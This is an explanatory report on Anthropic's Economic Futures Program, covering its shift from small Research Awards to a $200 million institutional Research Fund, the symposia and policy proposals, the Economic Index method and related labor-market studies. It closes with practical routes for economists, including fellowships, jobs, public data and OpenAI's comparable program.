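# Anthropic's Economic Futures Program as a Way into AI Economics

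## What is the Economic Futures Program, and how has it changed since 2025?

Through the Economic Futures Program, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, funds outside research on how AI changes work and the economy. The program began in June 2025 with Research Awards, which were grants of up to $50,000 for individual economists. Anthropic no longer takes applications for these awards, according to the program's web page, which still lists the old terms. The company has replaced them with a $200 million Research Fund for institutions. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the fund makes no direct grants below $1 million and doesn't consider proposals from people applying alone. An economist can still lead a project as its principal investigator, but a university, research institute or nonprofit has to submit the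 proposal.

### Why an AI company pays for economics

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alarmed people by saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The program followed a month later. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, tied it directly to those predictions. The article also reported that Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer of the rival company OpenAI, disagreed, saying that week that his company had seen no evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

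Anthropic (2025) argued in its launch announcement that there were already plenty of opinions about AI and the economy, and that policymakers needed research that kept pace with the technology. The company adds on the program page that no single organization, AI companies included, can answer the questions involved. Sarah Heck, who then ran Anthropic's policy programs and partnerships, told Albergotti that the aim was to get more people studying the subject. Spending on such research also fits Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a social purpose alongside its financial goals.

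Albergotti mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of using AI safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation. Whether or not they are right, Anthropic has a financial stake in the questions the program studies. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), the company included taxes on the output of AI models among the ideas for discussion, and acknowledged that they would directly affect its revenue and profits.

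Amodei's forecast has not come true so far. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) puts the US unemployment rate at 4.3% in early June 2026. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) described as in sharp tension with his chief executive's warnings. Amodei could still be right, since his five-year forecast runs until 2030 and the national rate can stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners. But the disagreement between the two men means that Anthropic, which funds the program, has no settled view of how large the problem is.

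### The Economic Index and the Economic Advisory Council

Two earlier projects fed into the program. In February 2025 Anthropic launched the Economic Index, a recurring public dataset, with reports, on which work tasks people use Claude for. On 28 April it announced an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications* named eight members:

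- Tyler Cowen, George Mason University
- Oeindrila Dube, University of Chicago
- John Horton, MIT Sloan School of Management
- Anton Korinek, University of Virginia
- John List, University of Chicago
- Ioana Marinescu, University of Pennsylvania
- Tomas Philipson, former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers
- Silvana Tenreyro, London School of Economics (LSE)

Some accounts say the Council has ten members. That figure comes from Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, an article from Korinek's business school that doesn't name the ten. Both counts are probably right for their dates, since the Council most likely grew by two within a few months. Verdict called the eight the founding members and reported that Anthropic planned to add others over time. Hendrick was writing later, since he mentions Amodei's remarks about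 entry-level jobs as recent news, and he places someone from the Wharton School on the Council. None of the eight fits that description, unless Hendrick meant Marinescu, who works at the same university but in its School of Social Policy and Practice.

Anthropic said at the outset that the Council's members would suggest where to extend the research behind the Economic Index. Korinek told Hendrick that he would also comment on the company's assessments of AI's economic impact. He took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher. Albergotti reported that Anthropic's in-house economists, rather than the Council, would choose whom to fund. The Council's influence is easier to see in the company's policy writing. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) draws on four members, who support faster permits for building (Cowen), a form of insurance for workers who lose their jobs to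 AI (Marinescu), the study of taxes on AI output (Korinek) and value-added taxes (Horton).

### The launch of June 2025

Anthropic announced the program on 27 June 2025 with three parts. The first was research grants and API credits, which are prepaid use of an AI model through a programming interface. An economist might use the credits to have Claude classify thousands of job advertisements or company reports. The second was a series of symposia where researchers would present policy proposals to officials and people from industry, beginning at Georgetown University in Washington in September and the LSE in London in November. For the third, Anthropic promised to extend the Economic Index into a longitudinal dataset, one that follows AI use over time, and to keep releasing it publicly. Anthropic combined the three because, it argued, better data would lead to better research, and better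 research to better policy. It also invited independent research institutions to propose partnerships, offering API credits and other resources.

For most economists the attraction was the Research Awards. The terms were these:

| Term | What Anthropic offered or asked |
|---|---|
| Money | $10,000 to $50,000 for data access, research assistants or other direct costs |
| API credits | $5,000 of Claude use for computational analysis |
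| Help with data | Consultation on analyzing the Economic Index |
| Subject | Original empirical work on AI's effects on jobs, productivity or the distribution of income |
| Deadline | Findings presented and shared within six months of receiving the grant |
| Encouraged to apply | Academic economists, data scientists and PhD students with strong quantitative training |

Applications were open on a rolling basis, with the first awards due in mid-August, about seven weeks after the announcement, which is quick for a research funder. The six-month deadline was also short for economics, where a paper can take years to get from first draft to journal. It suited researchers who already had a dataset and a question, or who could collect data fast. It largely excluded studies that would follow workers through a retraining course and measure their earnings two years later.

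Anthropic suggested a long list of questions, including how quickly new AI-related jobs appear compared with how quickly AI displaces workers from existing jobs or tasks, why a capable technology might not show up in measured productivity, and how tax systems should adapt if machines become more productive relative to labor. Albergotti asked Heck how today's statistics could reveal much about tomorrow's AI tools. She answered that people were already using AI widely enough for researchers who looked hard to see effects, and that some of the work could go into building methods before larger changes arrived. Heck also said she wanted the program to be as politically agnostic as possible, with researchers with varied ideologies from around the world.

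The company planned to make between 20 and 50 awards, which would have cost between $200,000 (20 grants at the minimum amount) and $2.5 million (50 at the maximum) in cash. The scheme was small compared with what followed.

### From small grants to a $200 million fund

At first the program grew without changing its character. In autumn 2025 Anthropic committed $10 million to it for empirical research and more symposia. In November, to coincide with the LSE event, Anthropic extended the program to the UK and Europe. Researchers there could now apply for grants and API credits on much the same terms as those in the US, and Anthropic promised more detailed figures on how Europeans use Claude.

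On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank on the effects of AI on society, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic said the Institute would tell the world what the company learns about those effects while building its models. It brought together three existing research teams. Economic Research tracks AI's impact on jobs and the wider economy, and the other two test the limits of AI systems and study how people use them. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) named two economics hires. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI, joined to connect the economics work with the training of models. The other was Korinek, previously an unpaid outside adviser on the Council, which had been announced less than a year earlier. He took leave from his chair at Virginia to lead research on how AI could transform economic activity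 altogether.

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, twenty times what it had committed the previous autumn. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called the fund an "evolution" of the existing program. The pledge accompanied the Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals for how the US government should respond to different levels of AI-driven unemployment, and a separate $150 million fellowship program for people early in their careers. The fund would pay for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies, but Huamani, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that details were scant.

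Her report also shows how much political attention the subject was getting that week. OpenAI had published goals for sharing the gains from AI two days earlier, and President Trump told reporters on the day of the pledge that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they were moving toward going public. It was a good week to make such a pledge, though this doesn't prove that the pledge was public relations.

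Anthropic gave more details in the research agenda it published on 22 July, including two reasons for moving away from small grants. It expects ambitious projects and large grants to have the most impact, and says it had always thought it important to fund big outside bets. It had also found it "hard for us to scale capacity to manage many small grants". It gave no figures for either claim.

The administrative reason is plausible. A funder has to read the application, draw up an agreement and follow the progress of a $50,000 project much as it does for a $5 million one, so a hundred small grants take far more staff time than one large grant of the same total value. Small grants could still partly return, since Anthropic said it would like to work with partners who could scale up a program of effective small pilots. Those partners would presumably manage the grants.

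The argument from impact depends on what one wants to learn, and Anthropic had changed what it wanted to learn. The Research Awards supported studies of what AI was doing to the economy, and a capable PhD student with a good dataset can contribute to that for $50,000. The Research Fund is mainly for testing what might help. Its preferred methods are pilots and randomized controlled trials, which assign people or firms to a program by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcomes to the program. A Research Award is too small to pay hundreds of families a livable income for several years and measure what happens to them, so large grants make sense for that kind of work. Small studies of AI's effects could still be useful, and Anthropic did not argue otherwise.

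The Research Awards page says Anthropic is not "currently" accepting applications, so another round is possible. But given what Anthropic said about the burden of running these rounds, an economist would be unwise to wait for one.

Anthropic's most recent commitment is outside the program and much larger than the Research Fund. On 18 October 2026, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, Anthropic, 2026). The board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At the $965 billion valuation reported in the press in June, when Huamani was writing, 5% is worth about $48 billion, or about 240 times the Research Fund. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company puts the portion of its shares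 dedicated to the public good at roughly 20%, including the founders' and employees' own pledges.

The new fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a conventional charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It gave labor as an example of a problem the fund might take on, citing the $200 million already committed and writing that "bolder approaches may be needed". It mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct distributions to particular groups of people as possibilities, but not research grants, so for now the Research Fund remains the part of Anthropic's giving relevant to an economist with a study to propose.

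## Who received support, and what has the program produced?

There seems to be no public list of Research Award winners or count of applicants. Anthropic doesn't say on its program pages how many awards it made. Searches of the web and the preprint site arXiv found no paper that credits an award in its acknowledgements. The searches did not separately cover National Bureau of Economic Research working papers, the preprint site SSRN, university news pages or economists' CVs, so winners may appear there.

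The awards had a six-month deadline, so the first results were due around February 2026 and there should be something to find by now. Some economists may have presented their results without posting a paper, or posted a paper without naming the program. Until those papers are found, outsiders can't judge the awards by the research they paid for. The Research Fund has no known recipients. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Economic Futures* web page listed the fund's priorities but named no grantees.

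### What the partner institutions received

The best-documented support went to the Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago's center for economic research. Anthropic promised its faculty access to Claude for Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organizations, training in using AI for economic research, and online workshops on how the company measures AI's economic effects. Anthropic mentioned no money in the announcement and described the partnership as an extension of the Economic Index, although the partnership also fits the invitation Anthropic made to research institutions when it launched the program.

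The Chicago economists were to study how AI adoption affects measured productivity, how tasks and skills within occupations are shifting, and which groups gain or lose. Benjamin Krause, the institute's executive director, said they would be able to "engage directly with the data". Anthropic didn't say whether this included data beyond the files it already publishes. The partnership's value depends largely on the answer, because a university can buy Claude subscriptions but only Anthropic can supply unpublished usage data.

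The program also partnered with Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy and the LSE's Data Science Institute, which hosted its two symposia. Neither has reported receiving research money for doing so.

### The symposia in Washington and London

Anyone who wanted to present had to send a brief of two or three pages. Anthropic asked for concrete recommendations, based on empirical evidence, that governments or organizations could adopt within 18 months. It offered the chosen presenters travel, accommodation, a fee and possible help putting their ideas into practice. LSE (2025) set the same 18-month limit in its call for the London event. The limit favored adjustments to existing programs over plans for a transformed economy.

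Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals* covers both the awardees who gave "lightning talks" at the Washington symposium in September 2025 and those who did not present. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI's impacts*, Amodei opened the half-day event by calling for urgent thought about how to share the wealth that AI creates. Tyler Cowen, of the Economic Advisory Council, then interviewed Jack Clark. Andreas Kern, who teaches at McCourt, proposed using AI to build early warning systems for financial crises, since central banks already look for patterns that signal trouble in their banking systems. Abigail Ball, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, presented a grant for training workers on the job.

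The London symposium followed on 5 November. LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025) names three presenters: Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, Anna Valero of the LSE and Maximilian Kasy of Oxford. The event mixed proposals from the open call with work by established researchers, but LSE doesn't say which of the three came through the open call or describe what they proposed. Peter McCrory presented findings from the Economic Index. The day ended with roundtables on automation and the labor market, on taxes and social insurance, and on governments' ability to measure AI's effects.

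### Three of the proposals

Between the two events, on 14 October 2025, Anthropic published a post setting out nine categories of policy, grouped by whether they suit nearly all scenarios, moderate disruption or fast-moving disruption. Anthropic said most of them came from the symposia, the Council and independent researchers, and it didn't commit itself to any.

Ball and her colleague Oren Cass want the US government to pay employers a workforce training grant of $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee positions with structured training. Employers could run the training alone or with other firms, unions or community colleges. American Compass proposes funding the grant by redirecting existing higher education subsidies.

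The grant is attractive because an employer who has created a position has some reason to train the person well, but the government may end up paying for training that firms would have provided anyway. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 56 randomized studies of job-training programs. Workshift reported that they found only small effects from programs that lasted six months on average and cost about $13,000 per person. The review left out apprenticeships, which are the closest thing to what Ball and Cass have in mind, so it doesn't settle whether this grant would work.

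**Automation Adjustment Assistance.** Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning model their proposal on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program that offered retraining and income support to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. They suggest a similar starting budget of about $700 million a year, with built-in rules for raising or lowering it as AI displaces more or fewer workers. If the program had to grow, a tax on the AI revenues of very large companies could pay for it.

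At $13,000 a person, $700 million would train about 54,000 people. A one-point rise in the US unemployment rate means about 1.7 million more people out of work, so the rules for expansion matter far more than the starting budget. Eligibility is also a problem. Under the trade program, officials had to certify that foreign trade had contributed to a layoff. Showing that AI had contributed would be harder, particularly when a company reorganizes for several reasons at once, and graduates who never found a job would have no layoff to certify. The idea still has support outside Anthropic. Karen Dynan of Harvard and her colleagues studied four scenarios for AI and recommend a limited, modernized version of the trade program, according to Windfall Trust's summary in *Brief #14*.

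**Taxes on tokens or compute.** AI companies usually measure and bill for use of their models in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek suggest that governments could tax tokens sold to end users, much like a sales tax, while people still do most of the consuming. Taxing compute, the chips and other hardware that AI runs on, would discourage investment and so reduce growth. Lockwood and Korinek would consider it later, when AI systems themselves use much of the economy's resources and taxes on wages and human spending no longer raise enough money.

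It is hard to decide who counts as an end user. Windfall Trust cites an estimate that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from API calls, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products and operations. Exempting these businesses would leave most of the market untaxed, but taxing them would raise production costs, the kind of distortion the proposal is meant to delay.

Tokens are also an uneven measure of value. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A flat tax per token would therefore fall more heavily on some lower-paid work than on some better-paid work.

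McCrory has since given another reason for the tax. 赵 (2026) reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* that at Harvard in September 2026, he compared it to taxes on carbon or tobacco, which exist partly to discourage use. The two purposes conflict, because a tax that slows automation raises less money for the people automation displaces.

### Which ideas reached the Economic Policy Framework

Eight months after the post, Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework, which, unlike the post, sets out the company's own recommendations. Brookings called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish such a framework. The framework has three tiers, and the unemployment rate is the main trigger for moving between them.

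Tier 1 applies at about 5% unemployment, a rate that looks normal even though workers may be changing jobs faster than they can adapt. The main proposal is to give every American a publicly supported investment account that they could draw on to retrain or relocate. The accounts might hold shares in AI companies, and Anthropic wants to start them early because they need years to grow. It also proposes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job.

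Tier 2 applies at about 10%, the level of a severe recession. Unemployment benefits would last longer without Congress having to act, and people who had exhausted them would get monthly payments for basic needs. At this level Anthropic would also support government rules to slow displacement, as long as they applied equally to every firm.

Tier 3 covers unemployment above historical peaks. Benefits would gradually move toward a common minimum instead of depending on past earnings. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for this tier beyond extending existing support, but it lists candidates for study, including a universal basic income.

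Several ideas from the October post return, some of them in a different place:

| Idea | October 2025 post | June 2026 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Training grants | Nearly all scenarios | Tier 1, for programs tied to employers; no amount given |
| Tax breaks for keeping and retraining staff | Nearly all scenarios | Tier 1, as credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
| Faster permits for data centers and power | Nearly all scenarios | Absent |
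| Automation Adjustment Assistance | Moderate disruption | Tier 2, as help for workers in hard-hit industries; name dropped |
| Token or compute taxes | Moderate disruption | Tier 3, as a possible source of revenue |
| Value-added tax | Fast-moving disruption | Tier 3, as a broad tax on consumption |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Fast-moving disruption | Tier 3, as a candidate for study |

Anthropic's position changed most on the token tax. In October it grouped the tax with policies for moderate disruption, but by June it was reserving the tax for unemployment above any recorded level. The company doesn't explain the change, which would delay a tax it would have to pay itself.

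Some of these ideas did not originate with the program. The reading list in Griswold's *Building a Techno-Industrial Workforce* shows that Cass had published the training grant proposal by 2022, and the investment accounts and wage insurance weren't among the October proposals. The symposia gave existing ideas an audience and probably helped bring them into Anthropic's own policy. Some have since become research topics under the Research Fund, whose priorities include retraining, income support and the investment accounts.

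Windfall Trust objects to using the unemployment rate as the trigger. Companies often respond to a new technology by hiring less, and people who give up looking for work, or never start, don't count as unemployed. The rate would then rise late and understate the harm. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, since it also advises governments to watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of national income.

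Anthropic's own modeling strengthens the objection. Its *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, describes three scenarios for 2030, which are separate from the Framework's tiers. In the most extreme, AI does nearly all knowledge work, and workers' share of national income falls from about 60% to 45%. Unemployment reaches only about 12%, compared with nearly 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in the Great Depression. Even this scenario would not reach the tier that Anthropic designed for transformative disruption.

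### How the Economic Index turns conversations into task shares

The Index is the program's most widely usable product. The latest report dates from June 2026, and the method has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** Anthropic takes a sample of conversations with Claude. Earlier reports each used seven days of data, whereas the June system samples a slice every day.
2. **Questions.** Claude reads the anonymized transcripts and answers the same questions about each. Anthropic (2026) introduced the current set in January, including whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use and how much Claude decided for itself.
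3. **Matching.** Software assigns each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of what people in each occupation do, and from there to the occupation that typically does that task.
4. **Counting.** Anthropic divides the number of conversations in each category by the total and publishes the shares.

Suppose someone asks Claude to fix a fault in an online payment form. Claude labels the conversation as work, and the software matches it to a task that programmers do. Roughly 30% of conversations match computer and mathematical occupations, which make up only 4% of US employment, so their share of Claude's use is about seven times their share of jobs.

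The occupation recorded in the Index is that of the task, which may differ from the user's. When a manager asks Claude for code, for example, the Index counts the request as programming. For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

According to the report, explanations are the most common result of conversations in Claude's chat and office-work products, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. A blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

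In the survey, 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. They worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing a job above 60%. Yet the people who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. This pattern held when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm, and enthusiasts may simply delegate more. The respondents were also far from typical workers, and only 12% were women.

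### From task shares to wages and jobs

Economists have to combine the Index with other data to learn how AI affects employment. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for the investment firm Apollo Global Management in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They matched exposure scores based on the Index to wages and employment in 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5.

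They then used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 with the change in the other occupations over the same period:

Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)

For example, if wages had been growing equally fast in both groups of occupations, and then grew by 4% in the exposed group and 6% in the other, the estimated effect would be −2 percentage points. The second bracket removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as inflation.

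Edlich and Slok report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead of layoffs. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Since $4,800 is 6.7% of a salary of roughly $72,000, the estimate probably means pay ended up 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, which is a large effect for so short a period.

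The lack of an employment effect is consistent with Anthropic's own work, which found limited evidence that AI had affected employment when it tested its exposure measure on early data. The wage result is harder to accept because the calculation assumes that exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) challenges that assumption in its title. If exposed jobs were already in decline, that decline could look like an effect of AI in a before-and-after comparison.

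The pattern of the losses is another reason for doubt. Edlich and Slok found a 24.3% decline among service workers and no significant change among top earners, while Claude's use is concentrated in computer work. AI may weaken the bargaining power of low-paid workers most. But something else may have happened to low-paid jobs in those years, and the Index can't rule that out because it began only in 2025 and shows where people ended up using AI, not when each occupation took it up.

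### What usage data cannot show

Even with better statistics, data on chatbot use have a more basic limit. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), she describes having to tell policymakers at a summit in India that such data would give them only part of the story. A worker's conversations with a chatbot don't reveal whether the employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. She said one has to watch a company redesign its whole workflow to see that coming.

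If an outsourced call-center worker used Claude to draft replies to customers, the Index would record a worker getting help with a task. If the client company then moved the job to an automated system built on Claude, the Index might show more customer-service use, but not that anyone had lost a job. Busier call centers could produce the same rise.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have answered Mishkin directly. Anthropic had already conceded much of the point in its June report, writing that "usage data only carries so much information" and that Claude's impact would ultimately show in employment and productivity figures. The survey was partly a response to that limitation, but workers often don't know what their employers are planning either.

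Data on firms come closer to what Mishkin describes but have their own problems. According to Windfall Trust, the expense-management company Ramp and the workforce-data provider Revelio Labs found that heavy adopters of AI increased both total and early-career headcount by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing firms may spend more on everything, including AI.

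In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that junior roles made up a shrinking share of the technical positions the company was hiring for, as AI agents took on more work. By August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise.

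This is much closer to the evidence Mishkin wants, because it connects AI use with an employer's decisions about whom to hire. But the share of junior roles at an expanding company can fall without their number falling, and few employers resemble an AI developer. An insurer or a hospital with a stable workforce would be more informative to study, and economists would need its hiring records as well as data on its use of Claude.

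## How can an economist get involved now?

An economist who wants to study AI at a hospital or an insurer can apply to Anthropic's Research Fund, but only through an institution and only for a project that costs at least $1 million. Someone working alone can instead apply for the Anthropic Institute's four-month fellowship or a job at the company, use Anthropic's public data, or seek another funder.

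### The Research Fund

In its research agenda, Anthropic opens the fund to accredited universities, other degree-granting institutions, independent research or policy institutes, and nonprofits that have run large field experiments. It expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, but would give more for a well-defined project with a large potential impact. Applicants can come from any country, though Anthropic acknowledges that its suggested topics lean toward the United States.

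The agenda has five priorities, each with several examples of studies Anthropic might fund. The table gives one for each.

| Priority | Example of a study |
|---|---|
| AI in firms and workplaces | Assign AI systems to teams by chance, and compare designs that workers helped develop with designs imposed from above |
| Helping people change jobs | Rapidly expand selected training programs for job seekers across a state, as a "fire drill" for mass displacement |
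| Income support | Pay people a livable income with no conditions for a long period, and track their families and use of time as well as their work |
| Worker stakes in AI-driven growth | Give residents a continuing share of the returns from AI infrastructure in their community |
| Public investment | Guarantee public-service jobs to displaced or long-term unemployed workers |

Anthropic will also consider ambitious ideas outside the list. Nearly all its examples require somebody to run a program, so an economist needs a partner as well as a research design. The fire drill would be especially hard to arrange, because a state government would have to expand its training programs before it had the unemployed workers to fill them. For the income study, paying 300 households $20,000 a year for three years would cost $18 million, not including data collection.

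$200 million pays for about 7 projects at $30 million each, or 40 at $5 million each. Anthropic originally planned 20 to 50 Research Awards, so it may support a similar number of projects with at least 80 times the money. Even if each project had five senior economists, only 35 to 200 people would lead a project.

Most economists who take part will therefore join someone else's project as co-investigators or research staff. A junior economist is more useful to such a team if they bring something it lacks, such as access to a state's unemployment records or a good relationship with a large employer. If Anthropic finds a partner to run small pilots for it, economists with smaller projects might be able to apply to that partner.

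Anthropic published a request for proposals and an application form alongside the agenda. Neither the agenda nor Anthropic's page for the fund gives a closing date, and the page was still online in late November, so the fund appears to be open. A team should confirm this in the request for proposals before spending months on a budget. Since Anthropic has announced no grants, applicants have no past winners to learn from and cannot tell how long a decision takes.

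A small institute that couldn't run a $5 million trial has one other option, which is to email Anthropic a short description of itself and the work it wants supported. In July, Anthropic's older program page still carried an invitation for independent research institutions to do this. The invitation dates from 2025 and Anthropic may have lost interest in it, but an email takes little effort.

### The fellowship in economics and policy

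For an individual without an institution, the most direct way into Anthropic's economic research is a fellowship at the Anthropic Institute. Fellows work full-time for four months with a mentor from the company and aim to produce public work, such as a paper. A late-October copy of the job posting, WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*, lists a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the US (about $65,000 over four months), £2,310 in the UK and C$4,300 in Canada. Anthropic also pays for computing and other research expenses, and may extend the fellowship.

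Applicants must be fluent in Python, which could exclude good economists who have always worked in statistical packages such as Stata. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so applicants must also have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, and they must live in that country during the fellowship. Fellows can work remotely or from a shared workspace in San Francisco.

Applicants don't need a PhD or published papers, according to USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, which advertised the fellowship to students graduating in December. Anthropic asks for a strong record of empirical research but treats experience in economics or policy as a plus, so economists may be competing with programmers interested in labor markets.

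The two economics mentors are Peter McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff. Possible projects include empirical studies of AI's economic effects and new methods for measuring its impact on work. The fellowship also covers very different subjects, such as whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders. One past project, by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, examined how AI affects the way people learn skills.

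The fellowship is closer to a temporary job than to a grant. Anthropic wants people who can take direction and don't need to pursue "a predetermined research agenda". Fellows might not get to see the company's unpublished usage data, because the posting describes economics projects that draw on external data sources and says fellows mainly use open-source models and public programming interfaces.

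The next cohort starts in January 2027. Anthropic accepts applications on a rolling basis, but December is probably too late to apply for January. The deadline for the January cohort of its sister program in AI safety research was 18 October. The economics posting was still up a week later, and it allows other start dates in some circumstances. Anthropic runs several cohorts a year, so a December application makes most sense as an early one for the cohort after January's. In 2026 the summer cohort started on 20 July and had a deadline of 3 May.

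For some fellows, the main attraction is the chance of a permanent job. In the May posting for the same fellowship, Anthropic (2026) said that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. The AI safety program reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic. Neither figure is a good guide to an economist's chances, because the earlier cohorts consisted mainly of safety researchers. The program began with AI safety, and in May Anthropic still described its expansion to other teams as new. An economics fellow's chances will depend on how many economists the company wants to hire at the time.

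Anthropic recently offered a different, better-paid fellowship, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, to people with a PhD, or equivalent research experience, in economics, philosophy, law and similar fields. It pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Fellows work on improving how Claude reasons about their subject. An economist might write economic modeling problems with known answers, then test whether Claude can solve them. Applications closed on 28 October. Applications for a separate residency closed on 22 November. Anthropic designed it for senior people, including professors in quantitative fields, who want to move into AI safety, with pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

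### Jobs at Anthropic

Anton Korinek's move from unpaid adviser to research leader in March 2026 is an example of how Anthropic hires for senior roles. He is the first author of the technical report behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an online model in which users enter their own expectations about AI and see what the US economy might look like in 2030. Few economists could follow his route, since he already held a university chair and had advised the company for months.

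The team's work is broader than the Economic Index. The recent studies on Anthropic's *Economics* page are about what work robots can do and what happens when AI agents trade on people's behalf. The team also funds outside research, so a staff economist might help choose grants as well as write papers.

Staff have access to evidence that outsiders don't. Wilmers and colleagues could study Anthropic's workforce because they had its internal records. Their findings are also useful to applicants. The share of junior positions is shrinking in technical roles, which may not apply to economists, but the change in what managers look for probably does. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. An applicant who can show how they check an agent's data work, and how they decide which parts to check, has a skill the company is short of.

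Anthropic lists vacancies on its careers page as they arise. It generally asks permanent staff to have a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and to spend at least a quarter of their working time in an office. It sponsors visas for permanent staff, though not for every role, so an economist in India or Brazil with no right to work in the three fellowship countries could still get a permanent job at Anthropic.

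### Research with the public data

Anyone can start working with the Economic Index data today, because Anthropic publishes the files. It has also added a connector that lets people explore them by asking Claude questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people, offers an Insights dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team wants to support outside researchers who study how AI affects wellbeing, reasoning and relationships.

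This work is unpaid, and every other economist has the same files. A new paper will usually need a second data source that others lack or haven't thought to use, such as a company's payroll, an archive of job advertisements or a state's unemployment claims.

An economist can still do useful work with public sources alone. A PhD student could test the assumption behind Edlich and Slok's wage result by matching the Index's exposure scores to published wage statistics from before ChatGPT and checking whether wages in exposed occupations were already falling behind in 2018 or 2019. The student could do this on a laptop in a few months and then have empirical work to show when applying for a fellowship.

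### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, now offers the closest thing to the old Research Awards. Its Economic Research Exchange, launched in June, offers each project $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for a research assistant (OpenAI, 2026). If the assistant stays for the whole project, the total is $40,000 for a two-month study and $115,000 for a year-long one.

Researchers also get access to approved data on how people use OpenAI's products, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI will never share conversations. The data are central to the program, and applicants had to explain what they could learn only from these data. They also had to do the analysis themselves, since OpenAI's economists don't prepare data for individual projects.

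The proposal was only three pages long, excluding references and appendices. OpenAI gave priority to people who had published on their proposed subject or who had unusual data of their own. It didn't restrict the call to large institutions. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first cohort. Several are from Harvard and other large research universities, but one is from Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, and another is from Seinan Gakuin University in Japan.

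Proposals were due on 5 July 2026, so the Exchange is closed. OpenAI's list included no second round as of 20 November. The first call gave applicants less than four weeks, so having a draft ready would help anyone hoping for another.

OpenAI also works with three PhD students as Visiting Researchers, from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School, and with three professors who join its economics team part-time as Economists in Residence. It doesn't describe an application process for either group on the same page. A student who wants to become a visitor should probably write to the team directly, ideally with an introduction from someone who knows the team.

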